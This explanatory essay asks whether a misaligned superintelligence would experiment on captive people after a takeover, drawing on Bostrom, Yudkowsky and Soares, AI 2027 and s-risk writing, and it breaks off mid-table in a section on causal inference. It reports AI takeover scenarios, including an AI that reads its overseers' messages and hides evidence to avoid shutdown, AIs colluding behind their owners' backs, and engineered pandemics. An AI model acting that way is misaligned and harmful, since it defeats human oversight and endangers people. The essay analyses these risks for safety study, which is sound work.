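# Would a misaligned AI experiment on living people?

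## What the question asks and what would have to be true

Most writing on the dangers of advanced AI concerns human extinction. A smaller literature covers what might happen to survivors. One possibility is that an AI in control of the world would keep some of them as subjects of biological or psychological experiments. Because nobody can observe such a case, people can only examine the reasoning behind it and compare it with real events, such as experiments on prisoners and laboratory animals.

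The question concerns an AI that controls the power stations, factories and laboratories, and that no human institution can switch off. It lacks some fact about people, such as how long a body lasts without sleep or how a crowd responds to a rumour. It can watch people and read the records they have left, build and run a model of a person, or change something in living people's bodies or surroundings and note the result. Under what circumstances, if any, would it experiment on living people?

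### Terms

A misaligned superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at nearly every task, with goals that differ slightly or completely from those its makers intended. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi for ever. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, so an intelligent AI need not be wise or kind. The thesis is about what is possible in principle, so it can't be used to predict which goals a real system would end up with.

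Takeover is the point at which such an AI controls the world and people can no longer stop or correct it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a paper on the risks of highly capable AI, similarly describes the harm as humanity's loss of control over its own future. People may or may not die in a takeover, but they cannot effectively refuse what the AI does to them, because they cannot stop it. A captive subject is a living person whom the AI holds and experiments on, and who has no power to refuse or leave. Such a person might therefore live in an ordinary house rather than a cell.

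A terminal goal, which Bostrom calls a final goal, is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve another goal. In Bostrom's example, hardly anyone has a drive to fill out a tax return, but most people do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with things they care about. Knowledge can be either kind of goal. A birdwatcher may want to know about herons simply because she likes them, while a fish farmer wants to know about them to protect his stock.

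Bostrom also argues that some instrumental goals, such as staying in existence, help with almost any terminal goal. If he is right, one can predict some of what an AI would do without knowing its terminal goal. A large part of the dispute over captive experiments is whether learning about people is one of these widely useful goals. Bostrom also warns, following the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, against assuming that a nonhuman mind would have human motives. Old science-fiction magazine covers made this mistake when they showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as if the alien would share the human artist's tastes. Imagining a superintelligence as a cruel scientist or a fond curator may be the same mistake.

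### Observing, intervening and simulating

A doctor who wonders whether coffee in the evening keeps people awake could study the question in three ways. She can compare the sleep diaries of people who drink it with those of people who don't. The diaries are observational data, meaning records of what happened while the investigator changed nothing. She can also recruit volunteers, give half of them coffee and the other half decaf, and compare how they sleep. This is an intervention, because she deliberately sets some factor to see what follows. Or she can run a simulation, which needs no volunteers, by writing what is known about how fast the body clears caffeine as equations and computing how much remains at midnight.

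Only the intervention requires her to do something to a living person. The diaries and the equations are substitutes, meaning anything used in place of a living subject to answer a question. Cell cultures are also substitutes, as would be a brain emulation, a computer model that copies a particular brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The methods also depend on one another. Somebody had to measure caffeine in real blood before anyone could write the equations, and a model that has never been checked against a living subject may be wrong in ways its builder cannot see.

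The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do, by its own goals, if it learns something before it acts. A traveller who will carry an umbrella regardless of the weather gains nothing by reading the forecast. Likewise, an AI that would act the same way whatever an experiment showed has no instrumental reason to run it.

### Four conditions

For a misaligned superintelligence to experiment on living captives, all of the following must hold:

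1. Some people stay alive after the takeover.
2. The AI still lacks knowledge about people that it can use.
3. Experiments on living captives are its best way to get that knowledge.
4. Nothing in its values or its circumstances rules the experiments out.

Opinions differ sharply on whether people would survive a misaligned AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differing opinions about AI risk, attributes to 12 speakers the argument that most possible goals have no place for humans, so a capable misaligned AI would displace or destroy them. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the writers also mostly expect a superintelligence to kill everyone. They allow that it might keep records of people or occasionally run emulations of them, but keeping records of people would not keep them alive. By contrast,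 Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, argues that an AI could find the energy and computing hardware it needs more easily away from people, perhaps in space, and that keeping people well would take negligible resources. Van Belle is discussing a sentient AI with its own moral beliefs, which a misaligned AI may not be, but the point about the resources needed to keep people well does not depend on that.

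A few hundred survivors would also be enough to meet the condition, so an argument that most people would die doesn't rule it out. The AI need not care about the survivors to keep them alive. The essay *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* gives the example of bees, which people could wipe out but instead protect because crops need pollination. An AI could similarly keep people alive because they are useful as experimental subjects.

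The AI must also lack some fact about people that matters to what it does next. The usual account of how a takeover would succeed makes this condition harder to meet. *Why They Disagree* sets out an argument that people could not control a superintelligence because it could model, predict and exploit them. An AI that had just done so would already know a great deal about human behaviour, and it would have less use for knowing more, since people would no longer be in its way. But it could be able to outwit people without knowing how their organs age. It would also have a lasting use for knowledge of human biology if its goals still referred to people in some distorted form, such as keeping them healthy by a strange measure of health.

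In the condition about method, "best" means best after accounting for the time and resources a method uses. A captive needs food, air, space and years to grow up, and experiments on a captive can go no faster than the human body responds. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares people with cows, which farmers keep for milk and meat. There would be far fewer cows if humanity could make those things directly. Likewise, the AI would have reason to keep human subjects only until a substitute gave equally good answers with less time and fewer resources.

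The AI's values could rule the experiments out if some concern for people had survived in its goals. Van Belle suggests a further motive: a superintelligence might treat humans as it hopes its own more powerful successors will treat it. He rates his confidence in this principle as high but concedes that no empirical evidence supports his list of principles, so it is best read as a possibility. Circumstances could also rule the experiments out, even if the AI had no concern for people. A rival AI might object, or the AI might have made promises on its way to power. Bostrom notes that an agent can have reason to adopt keeping its commitments as a goal in itself, so that others will risk making bargains with it.

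Because all four conditions must hold together, the scenario is at most as likely as the least likely of them. The rule applies to anything joined by "and". Someone who needs both fine weather and a six on one throw of a die has at best one chance in six, however good the forecast. If *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* stand for the conditions in order:

P(*A* and *B* and *C* and *D*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) × P(*C* given *A* and *B*) × P(*D* given *A*, *B* and *C*)

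The word "given" is there because the conditions affect one another. An AI with a strong use for human subjects has a reason to keep some people alive, which makes survival more likely. But an AI that spared people because it cared about them would be less likely to harm them in a laboratory. Multiplying four separate guesses would ignore these links, and the result could be too high or too low. There are also no past takeovers from which to estimate a frequency, so an overall figure would be no better informed than the guesses used to produce it.

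### Suffering as an end, a means or a by-product

Some experiments hurt nobody. A website that shows two versions of a page to different visitors is experimenting on them, and most of them never notice. An AI in control of a settlement could vary the street lighting or the wording of announcements and learn something from each change. Other experiments do harm without pain, like a drug that shortens life but causes no symptoms. Others involve surgery, infection or long isolation. The four conditions cover all of these, so even a firm "yes" would leave open how much the subjects suffered, though captivity would wrong them in any case.

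It matters whether an agent causes suffering intentionally or as a side effect of its actions. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* calls the first kind "agential" and the second "incidental". It classes the use of beings for scientific research as incidental, along with slavery, and compares such research to animal testing and past experiments on people who had not consented. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (jonleighton and david-veldran, 2026) likewise lists suffering that is a side effect separately from suffering that an AI inflicts to secure compliance or to deter.

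Experiments in the same laboratory could cause suffering as a by-product or use it as a means. A researcher who studies how wounds heal causes pain as a by-product, and would get the same data from a subject who felt nothing. A researcher who studies fear has to frighten someone, so the suffering is a means, as it is when captives are punished for not cooperating. Neither researcher wants suffering for its own sake. Only an AI with suffering as its terminal goal would, and DiGiovanni thinks most alignment failures are unlikely to produce one, because most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering. The exception is a near miss, in which training almost succeeds in making the AI care about suffering but gets the direction wrong. A contributor to the forum discussion *How likely are s-risks (large-scale suffering outcomes)* describes this as an accidentally flipped sign. Such an AI would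 have a reason to hurt people even without experiments to run.

An AI that experiments as a means to another goal has no reason to add pain. Causing extra pain takes effort and may spoil the result, since a frightened body does not behave like a calm one. But the AI also has no reason to spare its subjects pain when doing so takes effort or makes the results worse. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, point out that empathy evolved in humans for reasons that may not apply to a superintelligence with no rivals. They also cite West, who says of human cruelty that people are generally "not evil, just lazy." On this view, factory farms exist because they are the most efficient way to produce meat, and a cheaper method could end them. By the same reasoning, how much captive subjects suffer would depend largely on how hard their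 suffering is to avoid. If Van Belle is right that avoiding it would take almost no effort, even a faint concern for people could be enough to protect them from most of it. If the AI had no concern for them at all, they would not have that protection, however easy it was to provide. And where the painkiller itself disturbs the measurement, sparing the subjects pain would mean losing the result the AI wanted.

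### Comparison with an s-risk

Sotala and Gloor define an s-risk, or suffering risk, as a risk whose outcome would bring about "severe suffering on an astronomical scale", vastly exceeding all the suffering that has existed on Earth so far. Experiments on captive people might well cause suffering that severe. Sotala and Gloor grade outcomes as endurable, terminal or hellish. Their example of a hellish fate for one person is extended torture followed by death, which could also describe the worst experiments.

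Experiments on a laboratory population would be an atrocity but would fall far short of an s-risk. Suppose an AI kept a thousand people at a time in constant agony for a thousand years. That would add up to a million years of human experience, about as much as the eight billion people now alive live through in a little over an hour. Most of that hour is not suffering, but the definition of an s-risk makes the comparison with all the suffering in history, including that of animals. By DiGiovanni's figures, people were killing about 70 billion land animals a year for meat by 2020.

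It could reach that scale only if the AI bred people or copied them in vast numbers, and copying would be quicker. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds running on computers. Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for harm to conscious beings that exist only inside an AI's computations. Most of the s-risk literature on experiments concerns simulated minds of this kind, so its arguments about numbers do not carry over to biological captives.

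Another of Sotala and Gloor's categories fits a small laboratory better. A "net suffering outcome" occurs when, at some point in time, more people live lives filled mostly with suffering than lives filled mostly with happiness. The definition sets no minimum number of people, so a few hundred captives would be enough if they were the last people alive and most of them were miserable. The same laboratory would not meet the definition if billions of people outside it lived well.

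Extinction is also a separate matter. The essay *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)* gives the example of an AI that wipes out humanity and then simulates many suffering alien civilisations, which would be both extinction and an s-risk. If the last few hundred people lived as experimental subjects, that would be neither extinction nor an s-risk, but it would still be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's original sense, which includes any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

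## Arguments over whether an AI would want to study people

Writers on AI risk have suggested three reasons why a superintelligence might want to learn about people. It might need to control them, it might use them as a clue to what other civilisations are like, or it might be curious. Critics have answered all three. Since there is nothing yet to measure, both sides argue from analogies and from general claims about goals and resources. Their claims about which outcomes are likely are personal judgements.

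Many of the published replies address a slightly different claim, that an AI would keep people as useful helpers. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, note that a person and a chess program together play better than a person alone but worse than the program alone. They also expect that people would only slow down a superintelligence that was designing an experiment. That is a good reason not to employ people as scientists, but a weaker reason not to use them as subjects, since a subject, like a laboratory mouse in a drug trial, needs no skill.

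### Control

An AI that people can still switch off has an obvious reason to understand them: if it knows what would alarm its overseers, it can hide it. AI 2027, a fictional scenario of the coming years published in April 2025, describes how this might happen. Its AI, Agent-5, reads the internal messages of the company that built it, works out what evidence would make the oversight committee stop the project, and makes sure that no such evidence turns up. Senior officials talk to it for hours every day. AI 2027 deliberately does not give Agent-5 the power to talk anyone into anything, and says the story would work even if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as an ordinary corporate lobbyist.

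In AI 2027, Agent-5 gets what it knows about people from records and conversation. It has no captives, and it does almost nothing criminal unless it is extremely sure it won't be caught, so kidnapping people for experiments would be a foolish risk. Agent-5 or its successor must also learn a lot about human biology before it takes over, because the scenario ends with engineered diseases that spread unnoticed until a chemical spray triggers them. If an AI could learn that much without captives, it would have few biological questions left to answer afterwards for the sake of control.

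Once the AI has won, it has much less need to predict people. A commenter on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to far below one in a billion. These figures are guesses, but the conclusion would hold even if they were wrong by a wide margin.

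*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on what people's lives might be like under superintelligent AIs, places much of the danger in the time before AIs have an overwhelming advantage. An AI that held some territory while people resisted elsewhere would have both prisoners and a reason to learn how the others might behave. Experiments meant to help an AI control people seem most plausible then, and the reason for them would disappear once the resistance ended.

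### Evidence about other civilisations

A superintelligence that spreads through space may eventually meet others. People are the only known example of a species that evolved and then built advanced technology, so they might offer clues about what else it could meet. In an online discussion about AI risk, one participant argued that many superintelligences would preserve people for this reason. By this argument, even an AI that wanted only gold atoms would study its own origins to learn what kinds of aliens might take its gold. The participant did not claim this for every superintelligence, or even for 99 per cent of those that people are likely to build.

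A critic accepted the motive but pointed out that it would not protect anyone's quality of life. An AI that recreated human history to study it would also recreate the short lives and the misery. The critic also expected such research to take up a tiny part of an interstellar civilisation's resources, because each further round of modelling aliens would yield fewer insights the AI could act on. But a tiny part of the resources of many stars could still support a very large laboratory, so this second point limits how much of the universe the AI would devote to studying people and is little help in predicting whether it would keep a few thousand of them.

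Another participant asked why the AI would need living people for more than one generation, since one generation should supply plenty of data. The proponent thought the subject would take something like billions of years to exhaust, because knowing what aliens are like could be a matter of survival. The reply was that even if the subject were inexhaustible, keeping people would have to be a better use of the next unit of resources than anything else the AI could think of. This reply seems right. Most people spend most evenings doing something other than reading, even though a city library holds more than they could read in a lifetime.

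Critics also pointed to other sources of evidence. The AI could study AIs, which would exist anyway and could be far more varied than people. It could study animals, or design new organisms to test its ideas about evolution. It could also simulate some people, or actually raise some, and watch how they behaved under conditions it chose. This would let it see many histories instead of the one that happened. The critic who raised this last possibility offered it as a reason not to preserve human civilisation, but it also describes captive subjects. The proponent had no great objection to experiments that created living humans. The two disagreed about whether humanity would survive as a civilisation, but both allowed for experiments on living people.

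Studying people in a laboratory could teach an AI only a limited amount about aliens, because people are one species from one planet. The AI might learn in great detail how people came to build machines without learning whether that was typical. Raising groups of people in different conditions would help a little, though all of them would still have human bodies and brains.

The AI might also meet other AIs instead of evolved aliens, if the aliens' machines had replaced them. Its own history might then be a better guide to them than humans would be. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that superintelligent civilisations would reach the limits of technology long before their territories touched, so neither would have a technical advantage over the other. Knowing about the other side's biological ancestors would then matter mostly in bargaining, if it mattered at all.

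Yudkowsky and Soares describe the most plausible story they know of in which humanity goes on living after a misaligned AI. The AI keeps a record of the people it has killed, and its probes later meet an alien civilisation that wants to buy a copy. The aliens use the copy to run digital people for their own purposes, so nobody in the story needs a living human body. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies calls the result an "alien zoo" and does not count it as a happy ending.

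### Curiosity as a goal in itself

An AI might also want knowledge for its own sake. In 2023 Elon Musk said that his new company, xAI, would try to build a "maximally curious" AI that wanted above all to understand the universe. He expected such an AI to be on humanity's side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", much as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He thought this approach was safer than programming morality into an AI, which would require someone to decide whose morality to use.

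Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered him in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He observed that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity seldom benefits the flies. He argued that an AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness. It might also find both interesting, and let half of humanity flourish while the other half suffered as a control group for comparison. Or it might keep people in tanks and poke them to see what happened.

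Even if the AI began by studying happy people, it could lose interest once it had learned what it could from them. Alexander gives the example of scientists who built colonies of contented rats to see how they would turn out. Once the scientists found out, they went back to experiments such as timing how long a rat trapped in water struggles before it drowns.

Alexander also doubts leaving human society intact would be an efficient way to study it. The AI might do better to dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles, and then simulate people in any situation it liked. If crude simulations took fewer resources, it might prefer those. His example is the citizens in the computer game *SimCity*, who have little more than preferences about traffic. He does not know whether the simulated people would be conscious, and he does not think the AI would care.

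The AI also might not be curious about the same things as people. Alexander suggests that if the way fingerprints form turned out to be the most complicated thing about human beings, the AI might grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone sludge because it found their cooking too simple to be worth preserving.

Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everybody and then vaporise the living people as an inconvenience. It would use the scans for many rough simulations and perhaps a few detailed ones. Then it would simulate a trillion other kinds of intelligent creature, lose interest in all of them, and take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator. Alexander is partly joking, but the order of events matters because the AI would kill people once it had scanned them, leaving no living subjects. His example of dissection does involve living subjects,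 a few thousand people who would suffer a terrible but brief fate before simulations replaced them.

Alexander's argument relies on the undefended assumption that a scan would contain everything worth knowing about the person scanned. An AI might need living brains to find out which details a scan has to capture, and later to check whether its simulations behaved correctly. If so, it would have a use for captives until that work was done.

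Alexander also thinks that nobody could reliably build a maximally curious AI. Developers train an AI by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour, but different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. Suppose that a trained AI explores the jungles of Guatemala and sends probes to Neptune's moons. It might be curious in the ordinary sense, or it might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty. It might also value complexity, under a formal definition that counts random noise as more complex than people, and replace people with noise. He suspects that the goals nearest to healthy curiosity are unusually bad ones to give an AI by mistake, and mentions that he does not want to be vivisected. He proposes instead an AI that follows orders, so that its owner could tell it to try being curious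 and then tell it to stop.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares question whether an AI would be curious at all. They argue that a superintelligence could investigate the world and test hypotheses without anything resembling fascination, just as chess programs win without feeling the dedication that human players need. This would rule out experiments done from curiosity alone, but not experiments that served another goal.

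If an AI did have a drive to find things interesting, they think it could use the atoms in people to make something more interesting, such as new minds to study. For almost any set of values, they argue, the most fascinating possible mind would not be human. They compare this with an AI that loves symmetry. It would have little reason to keep people, even though people are fairly symmetrical, because it could make far more symmetrical things from the same atoms. Even if only humans met its strange standard of symmetry, the AI could clone the most symmetrical one and store the copies using as few resources as possible.

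*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses chickens as a precedent. Farmers wanted eggs and meat, so they packed hens into unpleasant conditions and bred some birds with breasts so heavy that they cannot walk. The book applies the same reasoning to xAI's plan to build an AI that values truth and curiosity. It argues that an AI that wanted truths from people would not choose the present population, living as they please, as its source.

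This is mainly an argument against expecting an AI to keep people free and happy. It does much less to rule out captives, and parts of it describe them. An AI that bred people to be better research subjects, and housed them with as few resources as possible, would be doing what the chicken farmers did. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this when they write that the outcome would probably be "horrible" if an AI did find something like humans the most fascinating thing possible, but they think it almost certainly won't. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they call extinction "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival, and expect the AI to use up the Earth for its own purposes. They don't claim to be certain, and compare their warning to shouting at a friend not to drink poison because it will kill him. A miracle cure might save him but leave him paralysed, and that possibility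 would be no reason to drink the poison.

### The race ending of AI 2027

Other writers expect AIs to become curious without anyone intending it. AI 2027 suggests this could happen because training rewards an AI for finishing tasks, and gathering information helps with most tasks. At first the AI gathers information because it has worked out that doing so will help. Working this out every time takes computation, so training gradually removes the step, leaving an AI that wants information for its own sake. In the story, Agent-4, the predecessor of Agent-5, acquires drives towards knowledge, curiosity and power in roughly this way. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves allow for something similar in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, where they consider an AI whose useful habits have become mixed with its goals, leaving it with something a little like curiosity.

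In the "race" ending, one of the story's two, the company and the American government keep going despite warnings because they fear losing to China. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4 and its research. The American and Chinese AIs later make a deal without their owners' knowledge and jointly build a successor, Consensus-1, which has no rival. It waits until robots and factories have spread over most of the available land, and by 2030 it considers the remaining people an obstacle.

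In one ending of the scenario "AI 2027", a misaligned AI releases a dozen engineered diseases in major cities in mid-2030 and lets them infect nearly everyone before triggering them. Most people die within hours, and drones hunt down the survivors in bunkers and submarines. Robots scan the brains of the dead and store the copies "for future study or revival". By 2035, laboratories, data centres and particle colliders cover the Earth, and a memory bank holds human genomes and brain scans alongside those of other species. Bioengineered creatures that resemble people about as much as corgis resemble wolves sit in something like an office all day, looking at readouts and approving of everything, because this satisfies a drive that Agent-4, an earlier AI in the scenario, picked up in training.

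The AI in the story loves research and has the whole planet to do it on, but it keeps no living human subjects. It gets its information from scans of the dead, and the only human-like creatures it keeps are there to applaud. The story gives no reason to think that the scans would answer every question the AI might have about people, but it does show how an AI could love research without being especially interested in studying people. The writers describe the later parts as guesses, comparable to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, and say they are not particularly attached to this version. Alexander helped write the story, so its resemblance to his own prediction is not independent support.

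### How many possible goals involve people?

The argument that most possible goals have no place for people also applies to experiments on captive people. Someone who knew nothing else about an AI's goal should expect it not to involve people. The chances aren't even just because the goal either involves people or doesn't, since the same reasoning would give even chances that it involves tortoises.

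Some people sharpen the argument by assuming that simpler goals are more likely, with each additional bit of information needed to describe a goal halving its probability. Describing a conscious human mind, and what should be done with it, would take a great deal of information. If it took only 200 bits more than describing a paperclip, the goal involving minds would be less likely by a factor of 2^200, or about 10^60.

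The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that AIs get their goals by something like a lottery weighted towards short descriptions, when in practice they get them through training. Developers try to give an AI goals that concern people, such as being helpful to them, and when today's systems go wrong, they usually pursue something related to what their developers were rewarding. Developers also train language models on vast amounts of human writing, from which the models learn concepts of kindness, cruelty and most other things that people care about. Goals can form around these concepts. Evolution, by contrast, shaped animals to spread their genes without giving them any concept of a gene. Goals that involve people are therefore much more likely than the lottery suggests.

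Such goals wouldn't necessarily involve living people. A badly learned wish to make people smile might be satisfied by microscopic pictures of smiling faces. But if attempts to instil human values pull an AI's goals towards human concerns without getting them right, they could make extinction less likely while making it more likely that people survive in captivity or some other dreadful condition. Nobody knows how large either effect would be, and the behaviour of present systems doesn't settle it. People who treat each strange failure as evidence of alien goals should also count the many ordinary successes.

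The counting argument also applies only to terminal goals. An AI that wanted only paperclips might still study people if what it learned helped it make paperclips. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that there are far more ways for an AI to do something else than to build a flourishing human civilisation. That is surely true, but an AI could run a laboratory to study people without building such a civilisation. Whether it would want to depends on what it still needed to know, which cannot be worked out by counting goals.

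### Goals that leave resources to spare

If an AI wants as many paperclips as possible, every experiment uses up metal and energy that it could have turned into paperclips. Critics of the alien argument could therefore insist that such an AI would study people only if doing so led to more paperclips than any other use of the same resources.

Some goals are much easier to satisfy. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-Focused AI Safety*, imagines a "paperclip protector" that cares about the safety of just one paperclip, and an AI that cares only about its own reward signal. He points out that AIs like these would have much more room for computations useful to them. After building the best possible vault, the paperclip protector would still have most of a galaxy left over. It could use the rest to reduce its remaining risks, including the risk that an unknown alien would one day take the paperclip. Even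 research of very little value would be worth doing, because the AI would have almost no better use for those resources.

Gloor's point is about computation, and it applies less clearly to experiments on living people. An AI with most of a galaxy to spare could run a human laboratory, but it could also run very detailed simulations instead. It might not mind waiting twenty years for a human subject to grow up. Its choice would depend on whether a simulation could answer the question at all. If it did simulate conscious people, Bostrom expects that it would discard them once it had nothing more to learn from them.

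### Slight concern for people

The discussion so far has mostly assumed that the AI doesn't care about people. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that even a little concern could be enough for an AI to keep people alive and well. According to the essay, the only resources that an AI with mastery of technology would really have to give up are matter and computation, and people need very little of either. If humans came across a civilisation of intelligent octopuses and could keep it safe and comfortable using trivial resources, they probably wouldn't choose to let it die out. Training on human writing might leave an AI with at least that much goodwill. People would permanently lose control of the future, but could otherwise live very well. Commenters were still citing the essay in February 2026, and its view of the resources required agrees with Van Belle's.

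The essay's case for good treatment also assumes that people would be useless to the AI. It argues that a mature superintelligence, unlike a farmer with his animals, would get nothing out of people and so would have no reason to keep them in bad conditions. This may well be true of labour, but if the AI had experiments to run, people would be useful to it and the comparison with farm animals would apply again. The argument therefore cannot be used to show that an AI would not experiment on people.

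Others doubt that the AI would spare even a small share of its resources. A commenter on the essay borrows a comparison from Yudkowsky. If an AI surrounded the sun with solar panels, it could leave a gap that let enough light through for the Earth, and give up about as small a share of its resources as a billionaire who gives away a few dollars. Yet people cannot usually get a few dollars from a billionaire by asking. Defenders answer that billionaires do give money away, and that humanity as a whole is a more conspicuous cause than any one stranger. The AI might also be in a hurry, in which case it could scan everyone, use the Earth at once, and rebuild humanity from the scans when convenient. That would preserve the species but kill everyone now alive.

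In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares notes that horses lost most of their economic value long ago, but there are still plenty of them because some people enjoy having them around. He agrees that an AI that felt that way about humans would not kill them, but he regards getting an AI to feel that way as a large problem that nobody knows how to solve.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI's slight concern for people could take many forms, few of them pleasant. People who love nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, or at least make parasites anaesthetise their victims. An AI that liked humans might also want to improve them. It might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for the end of the world. It might hold humanity for ever to the moral views of the 2020s, or decide that nematode worms count as people and build a paradise for them because they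 far outnumber humans. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions. The examples show that "caring a little" leaves open what the AI would do, but not how likely each outcome is.

An AI with some real concern for people might still experiment on them. A scientist who cares slightly about mice will give them clean bedding, but she may not give up a study she has spent years planning. An AI that cared slightly about people would likewise be least likely to give up the few experiments it thought really mattered.

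## What an experiment can teach that observation cannot

An AI with some use for knowledge about people would still have to decide whether a particular experiment was worth running. Decision theory offers a way to estimate this in advance. A separate theory of cause and effect distinguishes the questions an agent can answer by watching from those it can answer only if somebody changes something.

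### The value of information

The value of information is the payoff an agent expects if it learns something before acting, minus the payoff it expects if it acts now. An expected payoff is the average payoff across the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. The engineer Ronald Howard set out the idea in 1966 with the example of a company that is bidding for a contract and would like to know its rivals' lowest bid.

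Suppose an AI wants to flood a valley where 10,000 people live, and must first move them out. It can announce the move a month ahead and let people leave on their own, or it can send machines to carry everyone out overnight. The AI scores the announcement at 100 if people cooperate and at 20 if they hide and wreck machinery. It scores the overnight removal at 70 in either case.

If the AI thinks cooperation and resistance are equally likely, the announcement has an expected payoff of 60, so it would choose the overnight removal, which has an expected payoff of 70. If it could find out for certain how people would respond, it would make the announcement when they were going to cooperate and choose the removal when they weren't. It would then get 100 half the time and 70 half the time. That averages 85, so certain knowledge is worth 15 points more to it than acting without it.

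A real experiment would be less reliable. The AI might try the announcement on one hamlet, whose response has an 80 per cent chance of matching the rest of the valley's. The hamlet cooperates half the time, and the announcement then has an expected payoff of 84, so this case contributes 42 to the average. The other entries in the table are calculated in the same way.

| | Hamlet cooperates | Hamlet resists | Total |
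|---|---|---|---|
| Announce the move | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Remove people overnight | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| Choose after seeing the result | 42 | 35 | 77 |

The trial raises the expected payoff from 70 to 77, so it is worth 7 points.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected payoff of an ideal agent, meaning one that always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff and revises its probabilities correctly. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through the proof, which the table illustrates. The bottom row takes the larger number from each column, so its total can't be smaller than the total of either row above it. In symbols, if *f*(*j*, *k*) is the entry for action *j* and result *k*:

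Σ*ₖ* maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σ*ₖ* *f*(*j*, *k*)

The two sides are equal, and the information is worth nothing, when the same action is best whatever the result.

Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a person betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence. Torsell shows that Hosiasson, a Polish logician, had published a closely related argument in 1931. Good also counted searching one's existing records as a kind of observation, so his theorem gives an AI a reason to read what people have already written, as well as a reason to experiment.

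### After the records have been read

Suppose the AI first reads about hundreds of earlier resettlements, along with the valley's own letters and messages, and becomes 98 per cent sure that people would cooperate. The announcement is now the better choice, with an expected payoff of 98.4.

| Chance that people cooperate | Expected payoff acting now | Value of certain knowledge | Value of the hamlet trial |
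|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70 | 15 | 7 |
| 98% | 98.4 | 1 | 0 |

Certain knowledge is still worth 1 point, because there is a small chance that the AI is about to make a mistake. But the hamlet trial is worth nothing, because the AI would do the same thing whatever the hamlet did. If the hamlet resisted, the AI's confidence would fall from 98 to about 92 per cent, and the announcement is the better choice as long as that confidence stays above 62.5 per cent.

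Observation can make an experiment more valuable. If the records had raised the AI's confidence only from 50 to 60 per cent, knowing the answer for certain would have become worth 18 points instead of 15, because the AI's options would have been closer in expected value. But the AI cannot expect such an increase on average, because knowing everything about the valley's response was worth 15 points at the start, and any value the records provide is subtracted from those 15.

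How much 1 point matters depends on the stakes. An AI about to apply the same policy to a million valleys would care a million times as much about the remaining uncertainty, and might want a better trial. Higher stakes would not make the hamlet trial worthwhile, because its value would still be zero.

Good's theorem also assumes that observing something doesn't change it. News of the trial might reach the rest of the valley and send people into hiding before the announcement. A captive who knows she is being studied may also behave differently from a free person, which could mislead an AI that didn't allow for the difference. The essay *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* argues that Good's conclusion is false as a general claim and looks for the fault in his proof's assumptions. And the theorem covers only free information, while keeping captives takes resources.

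### Pearl's three levels

Experiments have a second advantage over observation. If an observer's records are all biased in the same way, a thousand more may leave the observer just as wrong. The computer scientist Judea Pearl explains why by sorting questions into three levels, which *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) summarises as seeing, doing and imagining.

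Questions of association are about what one fact suggests about another, such as what a doctor can infer about a disease from a symptom. Questions of intervention are about what would happen if somebody changed something, such as whether a headache would go away if the patient took an aspirin. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a headache that went away after an aspirin would have gone away without it.

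Pearl writes P(*Y* | *X*) for the probability of *Y* among cases where *X* happens to be true, and P(*Y* | do(*X*)) for its probability if somebody makes *X* true. If *X* is a falling barometer and *Y* is rain, the first probability is higher than the usual chance of rain but the second is not, because pushing the needle down does not bring rain.

Bareinboim and colleagues invent a drug to show how badly an observer can go wrong. Some patients have a natural resistance to a disease, which nobody can see. Most resistant patients also have high blood pressure, and doctors who notice high blood pressure usually prescribe the drug. The drug helps resistant patients and harms everyone else. With 80,000 patients, their figures work out like this:

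| Patients | Took the drug | Survived | Went without | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 17,100 | 17,100 (100%) | 1,900 | 1,330 (70%) |
| Normal blood pressure | 6,100 | 100 (2%) | 54,900 | 16,830 (31%) |
| All | 23,200 | 17,200 (74%) | 56,800 | 18,160 (32%) |

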